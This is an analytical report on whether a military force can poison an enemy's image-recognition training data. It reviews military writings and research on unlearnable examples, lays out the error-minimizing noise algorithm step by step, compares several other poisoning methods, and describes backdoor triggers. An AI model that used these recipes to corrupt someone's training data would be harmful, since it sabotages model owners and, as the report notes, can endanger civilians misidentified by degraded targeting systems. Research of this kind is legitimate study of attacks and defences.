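# Unlearnable imagery: can a force stop an enemy from training image-recognition models on what its sensors collect?

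## The idea of denying an enemy usable training images

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, alters training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it is inaccurate in general. Its best-known form is the unlearnable example, a training image altered so that a model fits it easily but learns nothing useful for unaltered images. Computer scientists invented unlearnable examples to protect personal photographs. Before posting pictures online, a person adds a faint digital perturbation to each one, typically error-minimizing noise, which leaves a model with almost no error to learn from. If a company scrapes the pictures to train a face recogniser, the resulting model fails on unaltered photographs of faces.

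Armies have a comparable problem. Enemy drones, satellites and ground cameras constantly photograph their vehicles and positions, and the enemy trains image-recognition models on the pictures. Camouflage hides a tank from the camera. An unlearnable tank would show up clearly in the picture and an analyst would label it correctly, but training on that picture would not improve the enemy's model.

In this report, "the staging side" is the force that shapes what the cameras photograph, and "the collecting side" is its enemy, which gathers the images, labels them and trains the model. Computer-science papers on unlearnable examples often call the staging side "the defender" because it is protecting its pictures, while military papers tend to use that term for the owner of the model under attack.

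### How a force builds a recognition model

Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, of the US Army Cyber Institute, described the early steps in building an image-recognition model in a 2022 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, using a hypothetical system for spotting enemy armoured vehicles. The builders first decide what the model should recognise, such as all of the enemy's armour or one type of vehicle from one country, which determines the images they need. They then gather many images in different light, from different angles, with the vehicle partly hidden, and in infrared as well as daylight.

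The next step is labelling, in which an annotator marks the object in each image and assigns it to a class, such as "tank" or "artillery". Starck and his co-authors see a weakness here, because there are too many images for analysts to confirm that each one really shows an enemy armoured vehicle.

During training, the model predicts a class for each image, a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce that error. After many passes over the collection, the model predicts the labels well. The procedure does not specify which parts of the image the model should use. If every tank in the collection has a white smear on its turret, the smear predicts the label as well as the gun barrel does, and the model may come to rely on it. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for such a feature, which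 predicts the label in the training set but is absent or uninformative when the model is in use.

Before fielding the model, the builders test it on held-out images, which they kept out of training. The standard measure of an availability poison is clean test accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered held-out images, and a successful poison lowers it. A collecting side that tests on images the staging side never touched will therefore see that something is wrong. But builders often take their held-out images from the same collection as the training images, and if the smear is on the turrets there too, a model that relies on it will pass. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes the check as a test on clean data and warns that well-designed attacks leave accuracy on it high. That is true of attacks that aim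 at a narrow error, but not of successful availability poisons.

Finally the model goes into service, and new images flow back for the next round of training. Ukraine's military runs such a loop, with its battle-management system, DELTA, supplying most of the images in the Avengers Labs training platform. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026), a detector trained there processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Each round of retraining gives the side staging altered images another chance to get them into the collection, but it also gives the collecting side another chance to notice that the model is getting worse and go back to an older version.

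### Three aims of poisoning

"Data poisoning" covers attacks with quite different purposes, and Hershkovitz sorts them by aim.

A targeted, or integrity, attack is meant to cause one chosen error. For instance, the model might classify one type of missile launcher as a lorry but recognise everything else correctly.

A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger in a model, whose owner has little reason to suspect anything until the trigger appears. A 2022 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* describes a scenario that students at Texas A&M investigated, in which someone adds a particular pattern of pixels to some of the stop-sign pictures used to train a self-driving car. The car reads signs normally until it passes a speed-limit sign with the pattern, mistakes it for a stop sign, and brakes on the highway.

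The relevant kind of attack here is an untargeted, or availability, attack, which has no trigger and aims to make the model inaccurate in general rather than cause a particular mistake. A backdoor only has to add one association to a model that otherwise learns normally from everybody else's images, while an availability attack has to stop the model from learning from those images. The success of backdoors with a small number of poisoned images is therefore weak evidence that an availability attack would work with so few.

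Hershkovitz says untargeted attacks are comparatively easy to carry out and tend to work across different model designs. That judgement comes from research in which the attacker typically inserts or edits training files directly, which a force in the field cannot do.

An attack can also aim for something between one chosen error and general failure. Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, borrows a scheme that separates how specific an attack is from what it damages. A force might try to make the enemy's model fail only at recognising the force's own air-defence radars. That would be availability poisoning of a single class, and it may be more realistic than ruining the whole model.

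### What the staging side controls

Two limits separate the military problem from the one that unlearnable examples were designed to solve. First, the owner of a photograph can change any pixel in the file, but a force can change only a vehicle's paint, netting, panels and heat signature, and the ground around it. It does not control the distance, angle or weather in which the enemy's camera records the vehicle, or the blur and compression in the resulting image. Second, digital methods can compute a separate perturbation for every image (sample-wise) or use one pattern for all images of a class (class-wise), but a painted vehicle carries the same paint into every frame. Something like the class-wise method therefore seems a much more natural fit for an army. RAND has studied the feasibility of adversarial attacks on AI under operational conditions, though its study covers more than poisoning.

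The second limit is the poisoned share, the fraction of all training images that carry the perturbation. Someone protecting a photo album can alter every picture in it, but a force can affect only the images that show its altered equipment. The rest of the enemy's collection comes from other places and earlier dates.

The staging side also does not write the labels, so it cannot change "tank" to "bus" in the enemy's database. This limits it to clean-label poisoning, in which every altered image keeps its correct label. Decoys are a partial exception, because an annotator who mistakes an inflatable radar vehicle for a real one adds a wrong label to the collection without any intrusion. But this is ordinary deception of a person, and it works only until someone examines the image more closely.

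The Avengers Labs dataset holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence continuously adds to it. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) attributes the data to thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield. The ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* (2026) describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, which suggests that any single unit on the ground accounts for only a small share of the material.

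If an army facing this collection repainted all its equipment tomorrow, and every new frame showed the new paint, the enemy would still have the 5 million old frames. The poisoned share would be about 1% after 50,000 new frames, 10% after roughly 560,000, and half after 5 million. A force that repainted only one brigade would reach those shares far more slowly, if at all.

The numbers favor the defender more when the equipment is rare. In an invented example, the collection contains 20,000 frames of a certain radar vehicle, and the enemy adds 20,000 more after the vehicle's owners apply a pattern to it. The poisoned share is then only 0.4%, but the class share, the fraction of that one class's images that carry the pattern, is 50%. The two shares need separate names because they can differ this much.

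Raw archives are much larger than labelled collections. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored 2 million hours of footage since 2022. Sampling one frame per second would yield 7.2 billion images, more than a thousand times the size of the Avengers dataset. The collecting side has to choose which frames are worth labelling. However many drones film the staging side's altered vehicles, the staging side doesn't know how many of the resulting frames will be used.

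Footage collections are also shared beyond the forces that gather them. A US company added more than half a million hours of pre-labelled Ukrainian drone footage to its commercial training library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported that Britain would be the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs, after a similar data agreement between Ukraine and Germany in April. In Russia, more than 40 organisations have joined a Defence Ministry platform that gives developers of unmanned systems access to combat data, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A poisoned frame could thus reach models far from the front where a drone filmed it,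 and it would be mixed with a great many frames from elsewhere.

### What military writers have proposed

Officers and analysts have written about poisoning enemy training data since at least 2020. Few of them mean poisoning that makes a model generally inaccurate, and even fewer mean doing this to image models.

The clearest call for it came from Jacob Simpson in *Operations in deception* (2020), an article for The Forge, an Australian defence publication. Simpson wanted the Australian Defence Force to aim for "the denial of accurate data for ML training". The target was a "sensing grid", a system that fuses all sources of intelligence into one picture and predicts what an opponent will do next. Simpson argued that because no real data exist for future wars, the enemy will have to train its grid largely on simulations built from its own beliefs. Traditional deception can shape those beliefs,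 so that the enemy poisons its own data, and a cyberattack could insert false data directly. The data are things like flight counts, ship movements and radar signals, which a force can change by acting differently. The argument is harder to apply to what a tank looks like. The article does not test the idea, and Simpson expected the benefit to be short because the system would correct itself once fighting began.

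Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell came closest to the physical problem. In their example, an adversary knows that the United States is training a vehicle recogniser and paints a red star on any vehicle it suspects is under surveillance. The model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour, even though no one has hacked anything and all the labels are correct. In wartime, the adversary removes the stars so that the model misses the vehicles, or paints stars on civilian cars so that the model reports those.

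This is a shortcut, in the sense defined earlier, and it illustrates the mechanism very well, but it assumes a class share near 100%. If half of the training images show the same vehicles without stars, only the hull and turret predict the label in those images, so the model is likely to learn them. The paper does not test the idea or state how many starred vehicles it would take. Its purpose is to warn American developers that a model could miss armour or mistake civilians for it.

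Strom's thesis is the only one of these works with an experiment. In its scenario, a recogniser is trained on correctly labelled photographs of military vehicles from open sources, and an attacker seeds modified pictures among them. This respects the limit on labels, though the attacker is free to edit files. The experiment used points on a plane instead of pictures. Strom generated two clusters of points and separated them with linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that draws a straight line between two groups. The attacker wanted one chosen point to land on the wrong side of the line. It could either move that point directly, creating an adversarial example (an input altered to fool a finished model), or move a single training point until the line shifted.

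Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change had to be on average 164.9 times as large as the direct one. The poisoned classifiers were only 77.5% as accurate as before, a general loss that was a side effect of an attack on one point. This figure is weak evidence about large image models trained on millions of frames. A line through two clusters has very few parameters, so one point moved far enough will tilt it. A painted tank must also still look enough like a tank for an analyst to label it correctly, which limits how far its appearance can be changed. The attack worked less reliably when Strom tried a second method, the support vector machine.

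Perhaps more importantly, Strom's thesis assumes that the attacker knows the enemy's training set and algorithm. Strom observes that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage. In practice, the staging side would usually be in that weaker position. It would have to train a surrogate model, compute its patterns against that, and hope that they also work on a model it has never seen.

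American writing since then has tended to focus on hidden triggers. The *Proceedings* article treats poisoning as a backdoor threat to US systems. As evidence that the danger is real, it cites a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle and a Tesla steered into oncoming traffic. In both cases, researchers fooled a finished model without poisoning its training data.

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued for offensive data poisoning. The proposed methods are flipped labels and backdoors, delivered by cyber operation or, preferably, by a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme. Both routes require access that a force working only with paint and netting lacks. Conti also rejects general failure as an aim, writing that "The goal is not indiscriminate malfunction". The reasons are partly legal. A trigger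 confined to defined military situations keeps the effects away from civilians, and Conti expects that an enemy may keep using a degraded system as long as it still destroys things. This is a serious objection to availability poisoning, because a targeting model made bad at recognising tanks may also be bad at recognising buses. If the enemy keeps using it, people near the positions of the force that poisoned it bear some of the risk. Conti gives no data on whether any of the methods would work, and concedes that corrupted data would at most raise the likelihood of misidentification.

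Chinese military writers mix all the aims together, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, divides "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. The attacks on data include junk data, corrupted examples, and coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat or visual profile of another. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution alongside backdoors and adversarial attacks. Junk data sounds like a way to degrade a model generally, while a borrowed vehicle profile is meant to cause a specific error. The evidence in the article comes from exercises, such as one in the Gobi Desert where decoy guns drew the opposing force's fire and exposed its firing positions. Those decoys fooled sensors and targeting systems already in use, and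 nothing in the article suggests that they corrupted any training data.

Hershkovitz's memorandum is the most systematic of these works, and it clearly defines general degradation as a separate aim. Its pages on military systems list consequences that include missed enemy forces, friendly forces mistaken for hostile ones, and systematic misclassification of equipment. The memorandum reviews other people's work, and its sources for this passage include Conti's article, which reported no test. The physical demonstration it describes, in which a sticker made software misread a stop sign, is again an attack on a finished model.

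## How error-minimizing perturbations stop a model from learning

None of the military proposals explains how to alter a photograph so that a large image model learns nothing useful from it, but *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for ordinary digital pictures. In the paper's setting, the owner can change the pictures once, before publishing them, and cannot influence how anyone trains on them afterwards.

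### The min-min objective

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it falls towards zero as that probability approaches 100%. The correction that an image causes during training shrinks as the loss does. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 99% pushes up that label's score only one-fiftieth as hard as an image whose correct label gets 50%.

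If something other than the content of the photograph brings the loss close to zero early in training, the photograph will therefore teach the model very little. Huang and colleagues search for a small perturbation that does this. Their objective is:

min over θ of the average over all images of [ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, f_θ a surrogate model with parameters θ, and L the loss. The inner minimization finds the perturbation that makes the image easiest for the surrogate to label correctly. The outer minimization is ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit the altered images. The method is called "min-min" because both steps lower the loss, whereas an adversarial example raises it.

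The limit of 8/255 keeps the change hard to see. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and the perturbation can change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web images, the limit was 16.

### Computing the noise

The two minimisations depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them:

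1. Take an untrained surrogate model.
2. Train it for a few steps on the images with their current noise: between 10 and 100 steps, depending on the image collection.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed, go through the images and adjust the noise on each to lower the surrogate's loss.
4. Measure how many of the altered images the surrogate still gets wrong. Stop if the error rate is below a threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

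Step 3 uses projected gradient descent. For every pixel value, the algorithm calculates whether making it slightly lighter or darker would lower the loss, and moves it in that direction by 0.8 of a brightness level, a tenth of the eight-level limit. If this takes the noise past the limit, the algorithm clips it back, which is the "projection". It then recalculates and moves again.

Huang and colleagues keep the training in step 2 short, presumably because a fully trained surrogate would already fit the images using their real content, leaving hardly any error for the noise to remove.

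In the sample-wise form, every image gets its own noise, which the algorithm adjusts 20 times per round. It stops when the surrogate mislabels fewer than 1% of the altered images. In the class-wise form, the algorithm keeps one pattern for each class. It adds the pattern to one image of the class, takes a single gradient step, and carries the updated pattern over to the next image, so that the pattern comes to suit the whole class. It stops at a looser threshold of 10%. A fifth of the training images is enough to compute the patterns. Generating sample-wise noise took about 60% of the time needed to train a model normally, and generating class-wise noise took about 10%.

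### Results when every image carries the noise

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels square. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including aeroplanes, ships, trucks and several animals, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The usual model is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect edges and textures. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after Huang and colleagues trained it either on unaltered images or on images that all carried error-minimizing noise.

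| Dataset | Sample-wise: clean training | Sample-wise: altered training | Class-wise: clean training | Class-wise: altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 96.02% | 8.22% | 95.98% | 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.96% | 14.81% | 70.50% | 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes) | 60.42% | 12.20% | 76.52% | 2.70% |

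The two clean figures for ImageNet differ because the sample-wise test used only a fifth of the images, to save computing time.

Class-wise noise reduced accuracy more than sample-wise noise on three of the four datasets. That is encouraging for a force that can only use paint, but every training image in these tests was poisoned, and the effect weakens quickly once clean images are added.

Later tests of the sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 found a weaker effect. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reported 24.56% accuracy, and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) reported 32.53%. A model with 33% accuracy is still close to useless, but differences of this size suggest that the details of training matter, and the staging side would not know them.

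The staging side would also not know which type of model the enemy trains, but the 2021 experiments suggest that the noise can still work. Class-wise noise computed with ResNet-18 cut the accuracy of three other networks on CIFAR-10 to between 13% and 17%. The noise also worked when it was computed from different pictures. Huang and colleagues computed patterns on ImageNet, matched its classes to those of CIFAR-10 by visual similarity (an airliner for the aeroplanes, a container ship for the ships), and added the patterns to the CIFAR-10 images. Three networks trained on the result scored around 10%.

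Two smaller experiments come closer to the conditions of a painted vehicle. In the first, the experimenters confined the class pattern to a square patch and pasted it at a random place in each image. A 16-by-16-pixel patch, covering a quarter of the picture, still cut accuracy to 19.19%. An 8-by-8-pixel patch, covering a sixteenth, had almost no effect, and accuracy was 87.23%. In the second experiment, each class had two patterns and each image received one of them at random, much as if a force used two paint schemes. Accuracy fell to 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single pattern.

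### The shortcut explanation

A model trained on images with error-minimizing noise does learn something, so the method's original rationale, that low-loss images leave a model with nothing to learn, is only half right. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimizing noise. It labelled 99.99% of held-out images correctly when they also carried noise and 10.02% when they did not, because it had learned to classify images by their noise. A collecting side that tested its model on held-out images from the same poisoned collection would therefore see an almost perfect score.

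The perturbation is a shortcut, like the white smear on the turret. The best evidence comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They separated the perturbations from the photographs, gave each perturbation the label of its photograph, and tested how well a linear model could classify them. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can detect a consistent pattern but is bad at recognising a cat that may sit anywhere in the picture. It reached 49.9% accuracy on the clean photographs, 100% on error-minimizing noise, and at least 91.5% on perturbations from three other methods, even though those methods had quite different objectives.

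This is expected for class-wise noise, which is identical within each class, but surprising for sample-wise noise, because Huang and colleagues had assumed that separately computed perturbations would have no explicit connection to the label. Apparently the algorithm pushes images of the same class in similar directions even when it perturbs them one at a time.

Yu and colleagues then tested the reverse by making separable patterns themselves. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around that corner, turned each coordinate of a point into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down until it was faint. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with these patterns reached 13.54% accuracy, lower than with error-minimizing noise. The comparison is not quite exact, because they limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change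 to each pixel. Generating the patterns required neither a surrogate model nor access to the photographs, and took under three seconds on one processor core, while error-minimizing noise took nearly an hour on a graphics card.

The blocks were essential. When the experimenters gave every pixel its own random value, accuracy stayed high, because standard training randomly crops and flips the images, which breaks up a pattern without local structure. For a force, this favours a coarse pattern over a fine one.

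Such a faint pattern can outweigh a clearly visible animal because a model can add up evidence from every pixel value in the image. A random pattern might make half of the values eight levels lighter and the other half eight levels darker. If values typically vary by about a quarter of the brightness range from one picture to the next, the pattern changes each value by only an eighth of its normal variation. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The pattern's contributions all add in the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of values, while the natural variation partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of that number. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the combined signal is roughly seven times as large as the natural variation. A person looking at the picture doesn't add up thousands of tiny differences with the right signs, and so sees nothing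 unusual.

Zhu and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose a collection has N images in C classes, each image has d pixel values, and every value in a class's pattern is +ε or −ε at random. The altered images themselves, and not only the patterns, are then linearly separable with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

For CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing, because the subtracted term is far greater than one. With the same number of images and classes, the images would have to be about 335 pixels square for the guarantee to reach 99%. But the theorem is very conservative. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier built directly from the patterns correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered training images. The best linear model they could train on the clean images reached 46.53% accuracy.

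A shortcut also has to be easy to find early in training. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, random class-wise noise began to dominate only after about 15 passes through the training images. Until then the model was learning from the photographs, and anyone who stopped training then would have had a usable model. Error-minimizing noise held accuracy below 23% throughout training.

### A toy case

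Suppose a classifier with two inputs has to tell tanks from lorries. The first input is a real feature, a measurement of shape that averages +1 for tanks and −1 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. A classifier that uses only this feature and answers "tank" whenever the measurement is above zero is right 84% of the time.

The second input measures surface pattern. On ordinary vehicles it averages zero for both classes, again with a standard deviation of 1, so it does not help tell them apart. The staging side shifts it by +5 on tanks and −5 on lorries, but only in the training images. This is a class-wise perturbation because every image in a class gets the same shift.

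Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, weights each independent feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. The averages differ by 2 for shape and by 10 for surface pattern, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 5, and the classifier computes

score = shape + 5 × pattern

On the training images, the score averages 1 + 25 = 26 for tanks and −26 for lorries. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 5²) = √26, or about 5.1. The two classes are so far apart that the classifier makes about one mistake in six million images.

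Without the shift, the average score for tanks drops to 1, but the standard deviation remains 5.1. The average is then a fifth of a standard deviation above zero, so accuracy is about 58%.

Larger shifts lower clean accuracy more, but with diminishing returns. A shift of 1 would lower it from 84% to 76%, a shift of 2 would lower it to 67%, and a shift of 10 would lower it to 54%. Accuracy never drops below 50%, however large the shift, because the surface pattern is only noise on clean vehicles and misleads the classifier as often as it helps.

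The classifier still gives positive weight to shape, the real feature. Its errors come from the natural variation in surface pattern, which it multiplies by five. If every clean vehicle had a surface measurement of zero, the score would equal the shape measurement and accuracy would return to 84%. The collecting side would get the same accuracy by recalculating the two weights on clean examples.

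The toy example makes learning easier for the collecting side by supplying the shape measurement ready-made. A neural network has to develop its own detectors for hulls and gun barrels over many passes through the data. If the surface pattern has already brought the loss close to zero, little error remains to drive that development. So a real network may end up with bad features as well as bad weights.

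### Other ways to alter the images

Researchers have found several other alterations that work, and some of them need no surrogate model at all.

Error-maximizing poisons are adversarial examples used as training data. Huang and colleagues had found that sample-wise error-maximizing noise did not stop a network from learning. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that it did. They trained a model on clean images, then computed the perturbation of each image that most increased the model's loss, using 250 gradient steps instead of the earlier 20. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images scored 6.25% on clean ones, worse than guessing.

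Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. This would explain a score below chance, whereas a meaningless shortcut would not. The perturbation that makes a model mistake a dog for a cat consists of faint details that models use to recognise cats. The picture keeps its label, "dog", so a new model learns that those details indicate a dog. When it is later given a clean photograph of a cat, it detects the same details and labels the photograph "dog".

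They checked this by replacing the correct labels with the wrong labels that the first model had given the perturbed images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbations contained useful information about the other classes. The equivalent in the toy case is to shift the shape measurement by −2 on tanks and +2 on lorries. The two averages swap places, the classifier learns the rule backwards, and its accuracy on clean vehicles is 16%.

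On the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the poison was much more effective when the algorithm pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class. This reduced clean accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, whereas only raising the loss reduced it to 36.63%. The drawback for an army is that it first needs a good model trained on clean pictures of the classes concerned.

Autoregressive noise can be generated without a model. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues filled in the noise pixel by pixel, making each new value a weighted sum of the eight preceding values in a 3-by-3 window. Each class has its own set of weights. The process starts from random numbers, so the noise looks different in every image, but all images of a class follow the same rule. A small filter with the right weights outputs exactly zero on noise made by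 the matching rule, and convolutional networks consist of filters of this kind. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with autoregressive noise reached 11.75% accuracy. The same ten rules also worked on two other image collections. The noise was also tested against a vision transformer, a newer design that compares patches of the image instead of sliding filters across it. Autoregressive noise cut the transformer's accuracy to 19.66%, while error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise left it at about 41%.

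The one-pixel shortcut changes only one pixel per image, at the same position in every image of a class. The pixel can change by any amount, so the change can be obvious to anyone who looks for it.

CUDA, short for Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset, blurs the image rather than adding anything to it. It replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using different random weights for each class. In the ImageNet version the weights form a 9-by-9 grid. One of them, in a random position, is 1, and the other 80 lie between 0 and 0.06. Those 80 add up to about 2.4 on average, so they contribute most of the new pixel's brightness. The weights shift the picture slightly and smear it in a distinctive way, and both the shift and the smear reveal the class.

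The smear is visible, and Huang, Styborski and colleagues tried to reduce it with Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP). IRP applies the CUDA blur and then a second filter for each class, fitted to undo the blur as well as possible. The restoration leaves a residue that differs from class to class and acts as the poison. IRP raised the pictures' similarity to the originals from 0.561 to 0.775 on a standard scale where 1 means identical.

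The same paper compares the methods in a common set-up, with ResNet-18 and a poisoned share of 100%:

| Method | What it does to the image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 93.86% | 77.66% |
| Error-minimizing | Adds noise that lowers the loss | 32.53% | 6.32% |
| Error-maximizing | Adds faint features of another class | 12.45% | 8.18% |
| Linearly separable | Adds random blocks grouped by class | 21.47% | 6.62% |
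| Autoregressive | Adds texture made by one rule per class | 10.95% | not tested |
| One-pixel | Changes one pixel (five on ImageNet) | 27.24% | 51.00% |
| CUDA | Blurs each class differently | 21.89% | 6.10% |
| IRP | Blurs, then partly restores | 10.39% | 1.98% |

The inventors of IRP ran the comparison, and IRP came first in both columns. The ImageNet figures for error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise come from a training set a fifth of the size, and they doubled the usual limit for the separable patterns to 16/255 after the original strength had too little effect. The ranking matters less than the fact that nearly all of these very different alterations work. The exception is the one-pixel method on ImageNet, where training randomly cropped and resized each picture, which moves or removes the chosen pixels. A camera on a moving drone changes the framing in a similar way.

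### Where the shortcut explanation falls short

Autoregressive noise is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by Yu and colleagues' evidence, that a perturbation has to be linearly separable to work. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear test in 2023 and found that a linear model could fit only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of the clean photographs. The model perfectly fit the perturbations from most of the other methods, including sample-wise error-minimizing noise. The explanation therefore needs a looser condition, which is that the pattern must be simple for the kind of network that the collecting side trains. Autoregressive noise meets this condition because a two-layer convolutional network can classify it.

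The same paper also tested whether a poisoned network relies purely on the shortcut. If it does, its internal features should be useless for clean images. The experimenters retrained only the network's last layer, which turns features into labels, on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy on clean test images. The same procedure on a network with random features gave a baseline accuracy of 35.97%.

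Networks trained on images with error-maximizing noise reached up to 69.99% accuracy, those with random class-wise noise 66.79%, and those with autoregressive noise 58.73%. So these networks contained useful features, but the last layer had been weighting them badly, as in the toy case. With random and autoregressive noise, the useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated as training continued.

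Error-minimizing noise gave much lower figures, 39.56% for its sample-wise form, barely above the baseline, and 34.09% for its class-wise form, slightly below it. It seems to prevent most useful features from forming, as the original idea of leaving the model nothing to learn would predict. That idea is compatible with the shortcut explanation, because the model picks up the shortcut first, and the shortcut removes most of the loss that would drive it to learn anything else. How little else it learns depends on how quickly it picks up the shortcut.

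The 70% result does not give the collecting side a practical way to repair its model, because training on clean images alone works better. Fowl and colleagues trained a fresh network on the same number of clean images (5,000, a tenth of CIFAR-10), and it reached 82.30%. The 70% result is more worrying for a person who wants to keep a company from extracting any information from their photographs than for an army that only wants the enemy's recogniser to fail.

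In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) filtered the fine detail out of poisoned images before training and found that models could again learn much of the real content. Most existing perturbations therefore carry the shortcut in rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, which distance, motion blur and video compression also tend to remove. The *FUSE* method spreads the perturbation over both coarse and fine detail, but keeps the nested minimisation and 8/255 limit from 2021.

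### Beyond classification

Almost all of these results come from classification, in which each picture contains one main object and has one label. Huang and colleagues also tested face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. They trained one model on clean faces and one on faces that all carried the noise, and scored each by how often it rated a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair. The model trained on clean faces scored 0.9975, and the other scored 0.5321, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists methods for text, audio and point clouds, which are the sets of three-dimensional coordinates that laser scanners produce.

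A drone's software often has to do more than name the object in a picture. It may have to outline a vehicle pixel by pixel (segmentation) or follow it from frame to frame in a video. The accuracies above don't measure either ability. A network that can't tell a tank from a lorry could still outline both, or track a moving vehicle without knowing its type. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed unlearnable examples and four other kinds of protective alteration, and found that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks was scarce for all five.

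## What happens when only some of the images are poisoned

The near-random accuracies in the previous section all require every training image to be poisoned, which a force in the field cannot achieve. Huang and colleagues tested smaller shares in 2021 by adding error-minimizing noise to a random part of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and training a ResNet-18 on the full set. They then trained a second ResNet-18 on only the clean images. The second model's drop in accuracy measures the effect of having fewer good images, so any further drop in the first must come from the poison.

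| Poisoned share | Clean images left | Clean part alone | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 94.95% | – | – |
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 20,000 | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

With four in five training images altered, the model still labeled about 87% of clean test images correctly. At every share of altered images from 20% to 80%, training on the full mixture gave slightly better accuracy than training on its clean images alone.

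The noise still worked on the images that contained it. When 80% of the images were altered, Huang and colleagues also trained a model on only those 40,000 images, and it failed to learn from them. The 10,000 unaltered images were enough to train a fairly good model.

The table also suggests that altered images still improve a model's accuracy, whereas withheld images would add nothing. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 clean images raises accuracy by 5.5 points, while adding 40,000 altered images to the 10,000 clean ones raises it by 2.6 to 2.9 points. By simple interpolation, the 40,000 altered images helped roughly as much as 5,000 clean ones would have. At the 20% share, the 10,000 altered images also helped about as much as 5,000 clean ones, but that estimate is based on a difference of only half a point.

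### The same result with other poisons

Huang, Styborski and colleagues, who invented IRP, ran the same comparison with eight poisons. The only one not described so far is robust error-minimizing noise, which uses a surrogate model trained to resist adversarial examples. The table lists the poisons from strongest to weakest at the 80% share.

| Training set | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
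|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part alone | 92.38% | 91.74% | 87.84% | 77.36% | – |
| IRP | 93.07% | 92.56% | 89.89% | 85.70% | 10.39% |
| Error-minimizing | 94.02% | 92.72% | 90.71% | 85.75% | 32.53% |
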